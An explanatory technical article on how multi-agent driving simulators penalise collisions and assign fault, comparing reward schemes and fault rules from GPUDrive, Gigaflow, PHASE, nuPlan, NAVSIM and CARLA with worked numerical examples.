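# Collision penalties, fault and right of way in multi-agent driving simulations

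## How a simulated crash becomes a penalty

A multi-agent driving simulation is a computer model of traffic in which programs simultaneously control many road users, called agents. Developers of self-driving vehicles use such simulations to test their software in traffic and to train it, because learning to drive by trial and error takes far more experience than anyone could safely gather on real roads. In much recent work, the agents start out driving at random and improve through reinforcement learning, in which the simulator scores what each agent does and a training algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more common. A crash usually lowers the score, and the designer decides by how much and for which agents.

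Deciding how to penalise a crash was simpler when only one car was learning. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator of city driving with rendered streets, weather and simulated cameras. The learning car earned points for speed and for progress towards its goal and lost points for collision damage, and a collision ended the run. The other cars followed a fixed program, so the penalty could not change how they drove.

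Several newer simulators omit imagery to run faster, and can put learned drivers in many cars at once. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) runs recorded traffic scenes on a graphics processor at more than a million steps per second. PufferDrive is a faster rebuild of GPUDrive. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports training on 10,000 scenes in about 15 minutes, compared with roughly a day on GPUDrive. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), built largely at the robotaxi company Waymo, replays real traffic scenes and lets the user take over any vehicle. nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), pairs 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities with a test for path-planning software.

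### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars approach an unmarked crossing, A from the west and B from the south, so B is on A's right. The simulator gives each car 1 point for reaching its destination on the far side and subtracts 0.75 if it hits the other. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used these values in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* when they trained up to 64 agents per scene in GPUDrive.

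Ten times a second, each car receives an observation of its own speed, the nearby road, and the positions and speeds of other cars. Its policy, here a neural network, turns the observation into an action, which combines steering with acceleration or braking. At each step the car also receives a number called the reward. A penalty is a negative reward. The car's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one run of the scene.

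Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward at the first step. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), which trains 32 agents at a time in PufferDrive, sets γ at 0.99. Because the discount applies at every step, at ten steps a second a reward about seven seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one.

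With invented timings for the crossing, A can reach its goal in six seconds by driving straight on or in eight by stopping for B. At γ = 0.99, arriving after six seconds is worth 0.55 points and after eight seconds 0.45, so stopping lowers A's return by 0.10. A single penalty for a crash four seconds in lowers it by 0.50. If A may carry on after the crash and still reach its goal on time, driving straight on gives the higher expected return whenever the chance of a crash is below about 20%. A sensible human driver wouldn't take that risk to save two seconds, but injury affects the car's choice only through the numbers in its reward.

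Training runs an enormous number of episodes and adjusts the network so that actions that led to better returns than expected become more likely. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, keeps each adjustment small. In self-play, copies of the policy being trained also drive the other cars. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues used one shared network for every agent in the scene, with each agent acting on its own view.

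This arrangement is formally called a partially observable stochastic game. It has a set of agents, the state of the whole scene, a probability rule for how the agents' combined actions change that state, and the discount factor. Each agent also has its own observations, available actions and reward. "Partially observable" means that no agent sees everything. In the study with 64 agents, each agent sees only the present moment within 50 metres of itself, and it cannot tell whether a stationary car will stay parked or pull out. The arrangement is a game in the game theorist's sense because each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

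### Why a crash between learners is harder to charge for

If agent A risks hitting a fixed wall, A's policy is the only learned factor that affects the chance of a crash. With enough training, a higher collision penalty makes A keep further from the wall.

With B in the crossing, the chance of a crash depends on two policies. Using the same invented timings, and supposing that two cars which both wait lose two seconds each, the returns come out like this:

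| | B drives on | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A drives on | A 0.05, B 0.05 | A 0.55, B 0.45 |
| A waits | A 0.45, B 0.55 | A 0.45, B 0.45 |

Game theorists call this pattern chicken. A should wait if B is going to drive on, and drive on if B is going to wait. There are two stable arrangements without a crash, one in which A always waits and one in which B always does. The collision penalty doesn't determine which of these the cars settle on, and a larger penalty makes the crash in the top left cell worse for both cars without changing that. A priority rule would settle it. Under the common rule of giving way to traffic from the right, A waits. Self-play might arrive at that rule without instruction, since A and B see each other on different sides and a shared network can treat the two views differently, but it might equally well arrive at giving way to the left.

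The penalty also affects each agent indirectly, by changing how the others drive. If it makes B more careful, driving on becomes less risky for A, so training pushes A towards driving on even though A's own reward function hasn't changed. Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* that each agent's return depends on the others' actions, so the environment keeps changing from any single agent's perspective.

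Penalizing both cars can also discourage correct driving. If A drives into the side of B while B is crossing with priority, a penalty on B makes it less likely to cross next time, even though B was not at fault. Over many episodes, this may produce useful defensive driving or a car that hesitates when it should go. Qiu and colleagues penalize only the car at fault, as determined by their procedure, and report that this mattered for stable training and performance.

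### Penalty, score and liability

A training penalty is meant to change the driver's behaviour. After training, a metric measures how well the driver performs, and it can differ from the penalty in size and even in what counts as an offence.

The public CARLA Leaderboard penalizes collisions in its evaluation metric, and entrants can train with any reward or none. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* multiply the percentage of the route that a driver completes by 1/(1 + c), where c is the sum of fixed coefficients for each infraction, including 0.70 for hitting another vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. A driver that finishes the route scores about 59 out of 100 if its only infraction is one vehicle collision, and about 71 if its only infraction is running one red light.

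Before version 2.1 took effect in March 2025, CARLA's infraction penalty was exponential, and the CARLA team found that entrants scored well by making the simulation end partway along the route. Suppose a driver covers a fraction R of the route and infractions build up at a steady rate k. An exponential penalty makes the score proportional to R·e^(−kR), which peaks at R = 1/k, so a driver with k above 1 scores highest by stopping early. The newer formula gives R/(1 + kR), which rises all the way to the end of the route.

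The penalty used in training can differ from the metric used in evaluation. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained drivers by self-play in a modified PufferDrive on a map of Tartu, Estonia, then scored them in CARLA. The training penalty applied when a car's outline touched a red stop line. CARLA also records a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it is fully inside the intersection. In about 84% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected by hand, the light had changed after the car crossed the line. They suspect that the difference in definitions explains these violations. If so, the drivers had not been penalised in training for most of the red-light violations that CARLA recorded.

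Legal liability differs from both because it is an obligation to pay for real harm. A court or an insurer determines it after an accident, under doctrines such as comparative negligence, which divides the loss according to each party's share of the fault. A simulated penalty compensates nobody and is useful only for its effect on the policy. A penalty rule could therefore train careful drivers even if it divides blame in a way no court would accept, and a rule that copies the law faithfully could train them badly.

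### Involvement and fault

It is easy to identify which objects were in a crash. The collision metric that Fu and colleagues define for Waymax registers a collision whenever the outlines of two objects, seen from above, overlap. It does not record what caused the collision.

A simulator needs an explicit rule to assign fault, which means deciding which party caused the crash. nuPlan's rule applies to the ego vehicle, the vehicle under test. Karnchanachari and colleagues count a collision against the ego when it hits a stopped road user, one in front of it, or one beside it during a lane change. They do not count a collision when another vehicle hits the ego from behind or while the ego is stopped.

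Counting only the collisions that were a driver's fault, rather than all those it was involved in, can change a result considerably. One of the drivers that Sisask and colleagues tested in CARLA was in 15 collisions with other vehicles. In three, another vehicle hit it from behind; in one, a vehicle controlled by CARLA drove head-on into oncoming traffic; and in one, the test began with the car already in a collision. Counting by fault would probably reduce the total to 10 or fewer.

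Some of the difference comes from the traffic rather than the driver. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play* reports tests in which the policy controls all 32 agents and tests in which it controls a single ego while the rest replay recorded movements. Replayed cars don't react to the ego and can drive into it without braking. To reduce such false collisions, Karnchanachari and colleagues offer background vehicles that run on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a fixed formula for following the car ahead.

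### What the designer has to settle

Most designers first decide how large the penalty should be. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the simplest version as a fixed penalty for any collision, which treats a low-speed bump the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Other designers, including Sisask and colleagues, increase the penalty with speed. The penalty's effect also depends on the rest of the reward. The review repeats an example from earlier work in which an obstacle blocks the road and the car loses points for every moment without progress. If the wait is long enough, the car loses fewer points by driving into the obstacle than by continuing to wait.

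After a simulated crash, the designer has to decide which agents to penalize. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues give the full penalty to every agent that collides, whoever caused the crash. Qiu and colleagues penalize the car at fault, or both cars when their rule does not settle which one is at fault. A designer could also split the penalty in proportion to blame.

Designers can include priority rules in the fault rule, reward giving way separately, or leave priority out and hope that collision penalties alone will teach the cars to take turns. Explicit rewards for giving way seem to be rare. Abouelazm and colleagues cite only one work that rewards respect for right of way, and Cornelisse and colleagues still listed traffic lights and rewards for law-abiding driving as future features in the plans they published with PufferDrive 2.0 in December 2025.

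Simulations differ in what happens to a car after a crash. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues let it drive on and penalize it again for each new crash. Sisask and colleagues end the car's run only if its collision coefficient, a multiplier that varies from car to car, is at least 0.5. By default, GPUDrive gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, but Kazemkhani and colleagues let users add a collision penalty, end a run early after a crash, or both.

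Ending a run early is itself a penalty. If a crash at the crossing ended A's run but carried no 0.75 charge, A would lose the 0.55 points it would have earned by arriving. Driving straight on would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a crash were below about 18%, close to the 20% threshold for the charge alone. With both the charge and the early end, the threshold falls to just under 10%.

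## The size of the penalty and what happens after the crash

Whether a collision penalty of 0.75 is large or small depends on what else a car can gain or lose. In the reward that Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues used, the only other terms are 1 point for coming within two metres of the goal and a separate penalty of 0.75 each time the car leaves the road. The collision penalty is the same for a scrape as for a head-on crash.

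Because the car keeps driving after a crash, it can collide once, reach its goal and finish with 0.25 points. A car that drives safely but runs out of time finishes with 0, though most people would consider that the better drive. A second crash lowers the first car's total to −0.5, below the safe car's score.

Discounting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, reaching the goal t seconds after a crash outweighs the crash only if 0.99^(10t) is greater than 0.75, or t is below about 2.9 seconds. A car that hits something early in a nine-second scene therefore loses overall, but one that clips its neighbour just before the goal still comes out ahead. Among their worst failures, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues found more collisions in scenes with distant goals, where cars short of time tried to squeeze past each other. That is consistent with the arithmetic,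 although a shortage of time could cause some squeezing under a heavier penalty too.

### Charging more for speed

The obvious repair is to make a fast crash cost more than a slow one. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this in Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple that runs up to 150 road users in each simulated world. A collision in Gigaflow changes the reward by

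−(α + 0.1v)

where v is the car's own speed in metres per second and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 3. The final goal is worth 1 point, and so is each waypoint on the way to it.

Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on Gigaflow's but wrote the collision term as

−C(1 + 0.1v)

with C between 0 and 1 and 0.25 points for each waypoint. The two formulas look alike and behave differently at the bottom of the range. In Gigaflow, a car with α = 0 still pays for its speed, so a crash at 10 m/s (36 km/h) costs it 1 point, or one waypoint. In the Tartu version C multiplies everything, and a car with C = 0 crashes for free. With C = 0.1, a crash at 10 m/s costs 0.2 points, less than one waypoint. With C = 1 it costs 2 points, the value of eight waypoints, and eight is the most that a car receives in an episode.

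Both formulas use the car's own speed as a rough measure of how bad the crash was. If a car at 20 m/s hits a stationary one and both have α = 1, the moving car loses 3 points and the stationary car loses 1. This is a crude way to penalise the faster car more without a fault rule. But two cars that brush mirrors while travelling side by side at 20 m/s also lose 3 points each, even though their relative speed is almost zero. The penalty also rises slowly with speed. Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 m/s quadruples a car's kinetic energy, but raises the penalty for a Gigaflow car with α = 3 only from 4 points to 5.

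### Drawing the coefficient at random

At the start of each episode, both teams' simulators draw a value of α or C for every car, uniformly at random from a range, and give it to the car's network as an extra input. This lets one network learn a range of driving styles. Suppose that taking a gap in traffic at 10 m/s saves time worth 0.1 points. A Gigaflow car with α = 0 gains on average by taking the gap if the chance of a crash is below 10%, while a car with α = 3 gains only if the chance is below 2.5%.

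No car can observe another's penalty coefficient, so a driver approaching a junction has to allow for the possibility that the other car's penalty for crashing is very small. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted this uncertainty because it makes the policy robust to unpredictable traffic. With a fixed penalty, self-play would only expose a driver to others exactly as cautious as itself.

If the coefficients are random during training, someone still has to choose their values when the policy is used. Two teams trained policies across a range of coefficients and then tested them at the most careful end. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set α to 3 for every car in their long test drives, and Sisask and colleagues set their penalty coefficients to the maximum.

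Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) also used this technique in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They trained a teacher by self-play, with new coefficients drawn for each agent, then trained a second network, which sees only rendered camera images, to imitate the teacher. The second network is never penalized for a crash itself, so any caution it has comes from imitating a teacher that was.

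The Gigaflow paper calls its reward minimalistic, but the policy takes twelve reward parameters as inputs, and someone had to choose a range for each. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes reward engineering and randomization as brittle and labour-intensive, and instead adds a small amount of human driving data to self-play.

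### Raising the charge during training

A heavy penalty has a drawback at the start of training, when cars drive at random and crash constantly. Qiu and colleagues deal with this in PHASE, their self-play system for motorway traffic, by starting low. The charge for a collision is

1.0 × (1 + 1.69ρ)

where ρ (rho) rises from 0 to 1 as training proceeds, so the charge grows from 1 to 2.69. Only the car at fault pays it.

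The goal reward changes at the same time. Early on, any arrival earns 3.3 points. By the end of the schedule, a car that arrives at the wrong speed or the wrong angle earns a tenth of that, and a car that gets both wrong earns a hundredth. The crash penalty therefore starts at less than a third of the reward for any arrival, and ends at about four-fifths of the reward for a perfect arrival and eight times the reward for one at the wrong speed. A third term, which rewards progress towards the goal, falls to zero. The schedule is meant to let cars learn to reach the goal before the reward depends on how they arrive.

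Qiu and colleagues tested PHASE with and without these schedules on 512 recorded scenes from German motorways. Without them, the rate of collisions between vehicles rose from 0.7% to 2.3%, and the rate of collisions with the road edge rose from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference can't be attributed to the growing collision penalty alone, because the full system also makes traffic denser and lane changes more frequent late in training. When the reward changes during training, an update suited to the old reward can overshoot under the new one. The team used a more conservative variant of proximal policy optimization to prevent this. With the standard algorithm, the rate of vehicle collisions was 2.9%.

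PHASE also penalizes cars for missing their goals, and this penalty can be larger than the one for a collision. When a car ends up with its goal behind it, the simulator ends its run and applies a penalty of 8.3 times the remaining distance to the goal. That rate rises in step with the collision penalty, to about 22.3. If the distance is in metres, as the path lengths in the paper are, missing the goal by one metre is penalized about eight times as heavily as a crash throughout training. A car about to miss its exit would then have a strong reason to force its way across.

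### Drive on, disappear or stop

GPUDrive, the simulator used for both PHASE and the flat scheme, can let a crashed car drive on, remove it from the scene or stop it where it is. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues give practical advice on the advantages and drawbacks of each option, but do not report crash rates from a side-by-side comparison.

Cars keep driving after a crash. The simulator detects when two cars overlap but doesn't model the physics of the collision, so neither car bounces, spins or breaks. A blocked car can pass through the obstruction and take a penalty of 0.75 points. The benefit is that a driver sees much more of the road in each episode, including the part beyond its first crash.

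The drawback is that cars tend to freeze. A car driving at random hits a road edge or another car far more often than it reaches its goal. The training algorithm continually estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and after thousands of crashes those estimates become very low. Actions that tend to lead to crashes, such as accelerating, become less likely. Eventually the car may learn to stay where it is, which avoids crashes but brings no reward. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues recommend making the choice of actions random enough that cars reach some goals early on. PHASE addresses the same problem by starting with a low collision penalty.

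Removing a crashed car without an explicit penalty avoids the freeze, and the car still loses its chance to reach the goal. Early in training almost every episode returns zero, so nothing pushes the car towards standing still, and when it first reaches a goal by accident, the algorithm reinforces whatever it did. But the size of the loss from a crash depends on how much reward the car could still have earned. A car one second from its goal loses nearly a full point, while one that can no longer arrive in time loses nothing and so has no reason to avoid a crash.

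Removing crashed cars also causes practical problems. Early in training, most cars disappear within ten steps, so the simulator spends much of its time resetting scenes and drivers rarely reach the later parts of a route. Drivers trained this way may also behave unrealistically in simulations where crashed cars stay on the road.

Stopping the car in place comes closest to a real accident. The crashed car can no longer reach its goal, just as if it had been removed, and the wreck becomes an obstacle. Other drivers have to learn to go round it, as real drivers do, which makes training harder. In a narrow lane, the wreck can also keep cars that had no part in the collision from reaching their goals.

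Sisask and colleagues combine two of these treatments by ending the run at a crash only for cars with C of 0.5 or more. They end it because a real drive ends after a collision and earns nothing more. This cutoff creates a sudden jump in the middle of an otherwise smooth range. At 10 m/s, a car with C = 0.49 loses 0.98 points and drives on, while a car with C = 0.50 loses 1 point and every reward it might have earned afterwards.

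For that loss to apply only to crashes, the algorithm must distinguish a crash from an episode that runs out of time. If both simply stopped the rewards, a careful car whose time ran out would lose its future rewards just as a crashed car does. Sisask and colleagues and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore add the estimated value of future rewards to the return when time runs out, but not when the car crashes.

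Ending the episode after a crash can even work as a reward. If a car expects to keep losing points because it is late or stuck and every second is penalized, crashing spares it the remaining losses. Gigaflow's time penalty is tiny and stops while a car stands still, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say makes cars more willing to wait at lights and junctions. It also prevents the case described earlier, in which a car runs into an obstacle because it would lose more points by waiting behind it.

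### Kilometres per collision

It is hard to tell just by looking at a collision penalty whether it is large enough. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks for reward functions that offer a way to find out. They applied the checks to reward functions from earlier work on learned driving and found flaws in almost all of them.

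One check turns a reward into a crash rate. Suppose a safe trip returns S, a trip with a crash returns X and staying parked returns P. Driving and staying parked are worth the same when the chance of a crash is

p = (S − P) / (S − X)

If the trip is d kilometres long, a driver at this point of indifference has a crash about every d/p kilometres. That distance can be compared with the record of human drivers. If a reward still favours driving at one crash per kilometre, its crash penalty is far too small.

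The other seven checks test whether rewards added to guide learning encourage unsafe driving, whether the reward ranks whole drives as people would, whether a learner could exploit a loophole, whether something important is missing, whether anything counts twice, whether the designers tuned the reward by trial and error, and whether they described the task completely. The flat scheme fails the ranking check because it scores a drive that crashes and then arrives above a safe drive that never arrives.

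The survey predates all the rewards in this section, so the newer ones may do better. One example is the flat scheme on a nine-second trip at 10 m/s, where a crash prevents the car from arriving. Without discounting, S is 1, X is −0.75 and P is 0, so p is 57%. Over 90 metres, that is one crash every 0.16 km. If the car drives on after the crash and still arrives, X is 0.25 and p is 133%, so parking would not be the better choice at any crash rate.

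For cars that collect rewards along the way and may drive on after a crash, a simpler way to gauge the penalty is to calculate how far a car must drive to collect enough reward to offset one crash. The table assumes a speed of 10 m/s and typical distances between goals, and it leaves out discounting and minor rewards.

| Reward | Cost of one crash | Distance needed to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
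| Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.07 km |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, α = 3 | 4 | 0.44 km |
| Sisask and colleagues, C = 1 | 2 | 0.40 km |
| Qiu and colleagues, end of training | 2.69 | 0.07 km |

For human drivers, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 km for each police-reported crash in the United States, and a figure as low as 24,800 km per crash for San Francisco. The most demanding reward in the table falls short of even the San Francisco figure by a factor of more than 50,000. PHASE is in a worse position than its row suggests, because its reward also subtracts 0.07 times the gap between a car's speed and its target speed at every step. If speeds are in metres per second, a parked car with a target of 20 m/s loses 1.4 points per step, so standing still for a couple of steps loses more points than a crash. Parking is a poor comparison, though, because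 stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous.

By this calculation, none of the 2025 and 2026 rewards passes the check. Yet the Gigaflow policy, tested in traffic made up of copies of itself, averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. The check measures how much risk a driver should accept if its only alternative is to stay parked permanently. A driver can usually slow down for a moment instead, which loses far less reward.

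In the crossing from the previous section, driving straight on under the flat scheme was worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash was below about 20%, because, after discounting, waiting two seconds lost 0.10 points and a crash four seconds in lost 0.50. For the same two cars under Gigaflow's reward with α = 3, the break-even risk falls to about 0.3%. Waiting two seconds now loses only about 0.012 points, including the loss of a small bonus for keeping moving, while a crash at 10 m/s loses nearly 4. Before discounting, the crash penalty is roughly five times larger than in the flat scheme. Most of the remaining difference comes from Gigaflow's weaker discounting. Its discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a reward loses half its value only when it is about three and a half minutes away.

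The longer a car would have to wait, the more crash risk it should accept to avoid waiting. By the same calculation, a Gigaflow car facing a one-minute wait should accept a crash risk of about 8%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues were aware of the general problem and kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less, so that cars with a high penalty for running them would never gain by doing so. Waits at a busy junction without lights have no such limit.

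Raising the penalty until it passed the test would not be practical. To match the San Francisco figure, the penalty for a Gigaflow crash would have to equal the reward for about 225,000 waypoints. With that penalty, a beginner that crashes every few seconds would learn little except to stand still. Designers therefore set a penalty that cars can learn from, and count on cars nearly always being able to avoid a crash without losing much reward.

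### Charging for risk before contact

All of these penalties apply only on contact. A car that passes another with five centimetres to spare scores the same as one that leaves two metres, and an untrained agent learns that a situation is dangerous only by crashing in it. Some designers therefore penalize risk directly. A common measure is time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. The reward function can subtract a small amount at every step when this time is below a set limit.

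This gives the learner a signal in every close call, whether or not it ends in a crash. The signal matters most early in training, when the learner would otherwise have to wait for a crash, and in situations so rare that it would learn very slowly from crashes alone.

A trained policy does not necessarily need a time-to-collision term in its reward to anticipate danger. Through its estimate of future reward, the training algorithm passes the crash penalty back to the moments before the crash. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mapped these estimates for positions around a vehicle moving at 36 km/h. Without being programmed to, the network gave low values to standing still in front of the vehicle, and the danger zone moved behind the vehicle as the driver's own speed increased. The nuPlan benchmark includes time to collision in its score, and the Gigaflow policy, whose reward has no such term,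 scored 93.8 out of 100 on it, level with the best of the other methods listed.

Contact penalties are less effective at teaching cars to keep a safe distance. They don't apply to near misses, so a car can pass another at five centimetres without penalty if it never crashes. Gigaflow increases the distance in two indirect ways. It penalises harsh acceleration and braking, which encourages cars to slow down early. In the long test drives, it also made each car perceive vehicles as 10 centimetres larger on each side, which increased clearance without changing the reward.

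Risk penalties bring back some earlier problems. At ten steps a second, a penalty of 0.05 per step adds up to 1.5 points in three seconds, twice the flat scheme's penalty for a crash. If crashing ends the episode, a car in a long risky situation could lose fewer points by crashing early. A limit strict enough to prevent tailgating might also keep cars from merging in dense traffic, where small gaps are normal. Abouelazm and colleagues count such conflicts between objectives, and the way the right balance varies with the surroundings, among the main difficulties of designing a driving reward.

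A penalty based on time to collision is also harder to assign when many cars are learning, because the measure applies to a pair of cars. If one car closes on another at 10 m/s from 15 metres behind, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds for both. Penalizing both teaches the car in front to speed up or move over whenever someone tailgates it. Penalizing only the tailgater requires a rule for deciding who created the risk without a crash to examine.

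## Deciding fault from the positions of the cars at contact

Once two cars have touched, a simulator can assign fault from a snapshot of their positions, headings and, in some versions, speeds. The simulator already stores this information, so a snapshot rule adds almost no computation to training, but it does not account for anything that happened before contact.

PHASE, the self-play system for motorway traffic, uses a snapshot rule during training to decide which car is penalized. Two benchmarks for driving software, nuPlan and NAVSIM, use snapshot rules to decide which crashes count against the vehicle under test.

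### PHASE: behind by half a length

For a collision between cars i and j, Qiu and colleagues put car i at fault if

(pⱼ − pᵢ) · fⱼ > ½ℓⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the positions of the two cars, fⱼ is an arrow of length 1 pointing the way car j faces, and ℓⱼ is the length of car j. (The paper's text calls ℓⱼ the length of car i, presumably by a slip. For two cars of equal length it makes no difference.) The product on the left is the distance by which j is ahead of i, measured along j's heading. Car i is therefore at fault when it is behind j by more than half of j's length. The same test then applies with the cars swapped. If neither car counts as behind the other, both pay.

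For two cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the threshold is 2.25 metres. Both face east, and coordinates give metres east and north of the centre of car i. If i runs into the back of j, the centre of j is at (4.5, 0). The product is 4.5, which is above the threshold, so i is at fault. The same calculation for j gives −4.5, so j is not at fault.

If the cars touch side by side with j at (1, 1.8), the products are 1 and −1. Both cars are penalized, regardless of which one drifted out of its lane.

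Suppose j changes lanes from the left and clips the front corner of i, with j's centre at (3, 1.7). The product is 3, so i receives the whole penalty and j receives none, although j moved into i's lane. If j had been one metre further back, at (2, 1.7), both would have been penalised.

This rule gives a lane-changing car a reason to get just over half a length ahead and then move across, because the collision penalty then falls only on the car behind. The car behind should therefore learn to brake or leave a gap. One network drives both cars, so training could settle on drivers that push in when they are ahead and give way when they are behind. That might look realistic on a busy motorway. Qiu and colleagues don't report testing for this behaviour.

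This rule is easiest to apply to motorway traffic, because nearly all the cars face the same way and it is clear which one is behind. Penalising the car behind also makes sense there, since it can usually widen the gap by slowing down. Traffic law often starts by presuming that the rear driver is at fault in a rear-end crash.

### The nuPlan categories

nuPlan's fault rule judges only the ego. The documentation that nuPlan (2023) published for its planning competition lists one test in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the ego and one in which it doesn't. The rule matters most in the test without reactions, where recorded cars can run into the ego.

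*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) gives a version of the nuPlan rule with exact thresholds. It was written for BehaviorBench, a benchmark that tests drivers in traffic unlike the traffic they trained with. The rule first checks whether either party was stationary (moving at less than 0.1 m/s). The ego is not at fault if it was stationary, but it is at fault if it hit a stationary vehicle.

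If both vehicles were moving, fault depends on where the other vehicle was. The ego is at fault if the other vehicle was inside a 60-degree cone ahead of it and the gap was closing at more than 0.5 m/s. If the other vehicle was behind or to the side, the ego is at fault only if it was changing lanes, which means it overlapped at least two lanes and was drifting sideways by more than 0.3 metres relative to its heading. Distelzweig and colleagues require both conditions so that a car on a curved or narrow road isn't wrongly counted as changing lanes.

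The rules for contact from behind aren't quite consistent. In one sentence, the ego is never at fault, but the next sentence and the summary table include an exception for when it is changing lanes. The comparison below follows the table.

Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist always counts as the ego's fault. In BehaviorBench, these road users replay recorded movements and can't move out of the way, so only the ego can avoid a collision.

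An at-fault collision reduces the ego's score for that scene to zero. A collision that was not the ego's fault ends the scene, so the ego still loses its score if it has not yet reached its goal. In training, Distelzweig and colleagues penalize a car for any collision, whether or not it was at fault.

### The NAVSIM rule and a shorter version of it

NAVSIM takes the path that driving software plans at a single moment, simulates the car along it for four seconds, and scores the result against recorded traffic. That traffic never reacts, so NAVSIM needs a fault rule too. As Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define it, the ego is at fault in three cases:

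- it hits something stationary;
- its front touches anything at all;
- its side touches something while it is in an intersection or across more than one lane.

One at-fault collision with an object such as a traffic cone halves the collision score, and one with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist reduces it to zero.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues adopted only part of this rule in their 2026 work on adding a little human driving data to self-play. They count a collision against a car if the other vehicle was in front of it at impact and its own velocity pointed towards that vehicle. This definition is meant to exclude crashes in which another driver hit the car from behind or from the side, but it gives no angle for "in front". Like Distelzweig and colleagues, they use fault only for scoring. In training, a car loses 1 point for any collision.

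The shorter version does not cover side contact. A car that swerves into a vehicle beside or slightly behind it would not be at fault, because that vehicle is not in front of it. The car would be at fault under the nuPlan categories if the swerve met the definition of a lane change, and under the full NAVSIM rule if the car was across two lanes.

### Five crashes compared

The table applies these rules to five kinds of crash, with the red-light crash in both directions. PHASE's rule covers both cars, but the benchmark rules cover only the ego, so the table treats each car as the ego in turn. All side impacts are in the middle of the car's side.

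| Crash | PHASE | nuPlan categories (BehaviorBench) | NAVSIM, full rule | NAVSIM, shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car runs into the back of a moving car | Car behind | Car behind | Car behind | Car behind |
| A car cuts in, and the car behind hits its rear before it has finished changing lanes | Car behind | Both | Car behind | Car behind |
| A car runs a red light, and a car with a green light hits it in the side | Both | Car with the green light | Both | Car with the green light |
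| A car runs a red light and hits a car with a green light in the side | Both | Car that ran the light | Both | Car that ran the light |
| Two cars meet head-on, one of them on the wrong side of the road | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| A car runs into the back of a stationary car | Moving car | Moving car | Moving car | Moving car |

When a car runs a red light and is struck in the side, every rule puts the car with the green light at fault, because its front made the contact and the other car was ahead of it and getting closer. Two of the rules put it alone at fault, because the offender, evaluated as the ego, was hit from the side while driving straight. NAVSIM's full rule also puts the offender at fault, because the side contact happened in an intersection. But the same clause puts an innocent driver at fault when the offender does the striking, so the full rule in effect makes both drivers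 responsible for a side impact at an intersection, whoever had priority.

PHASE's formula gives a stranger result. Suppose the car with the green light is at (0, 0) facing east, and the offender is at (3.15, 0) facing north. The products are 0 and −3.15, both below 2.25, so the formula penalises both cars. If the impact is near the offender's tail, with the offender's centre at (3.15, 2.5), the first product becomes 2.5 and the formula penalises only the car with the green light. It penalises the offender alone only if the offender's front hits the rear corner of the other car. PHASE trains on motorways, where this crash doesn't arise, but a designer who used the formula for city streets would get these outcomes.

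None of the rules takes the state of the traffic light as an input, and adding it is difficult. Dauner and colleagues tried penalizing red-light violations in NAVSIM but gave up because the processed traffic-light data frequently showed human drivers running red lights when they had not. BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs yet.

**The cut-in.** Here the car behind is at fault under all the rules, even if the other car pulled in two metres ahead of it and braking could not have prevented the crash. Only the nuPlan categories also put the cutting car at fault, and only until it has finished changing lanes. If contact comes half a second later, with the car settled in its new lane, the crash looks like any other rear-end collision. (NAVSIM's full rule would count against the cutting car if the contact were on its side.)

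Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues note that some of the collisions counted against their drivers were almost physically impossible to avoid because a replayed car cut in abruptly. They write that how to test drivers fairly is an open question in both industry and academia. One answer is to check whether each car had kept a safe distance before contact, which requires a record of the seconds leading up to the crash.

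In a head-on collision, all the rules put both cars at fault, including the one in its own lane. If that car stops before the impact, it is not at fault under the nuPlan categories, because it is stationary, or under the shorter NAVSIM version, because it has no velocity towards the other car. PHASE's formula does not include speed, so it still penalises both cars.

The drawback of clearing every stationary ego of fault is that a driver can stop dead in a live traffic lane and never be at fault for the resulting collisions. BehaviorBench reduces the incentive to do this by giving no score to a driver that fails to reach its goal.

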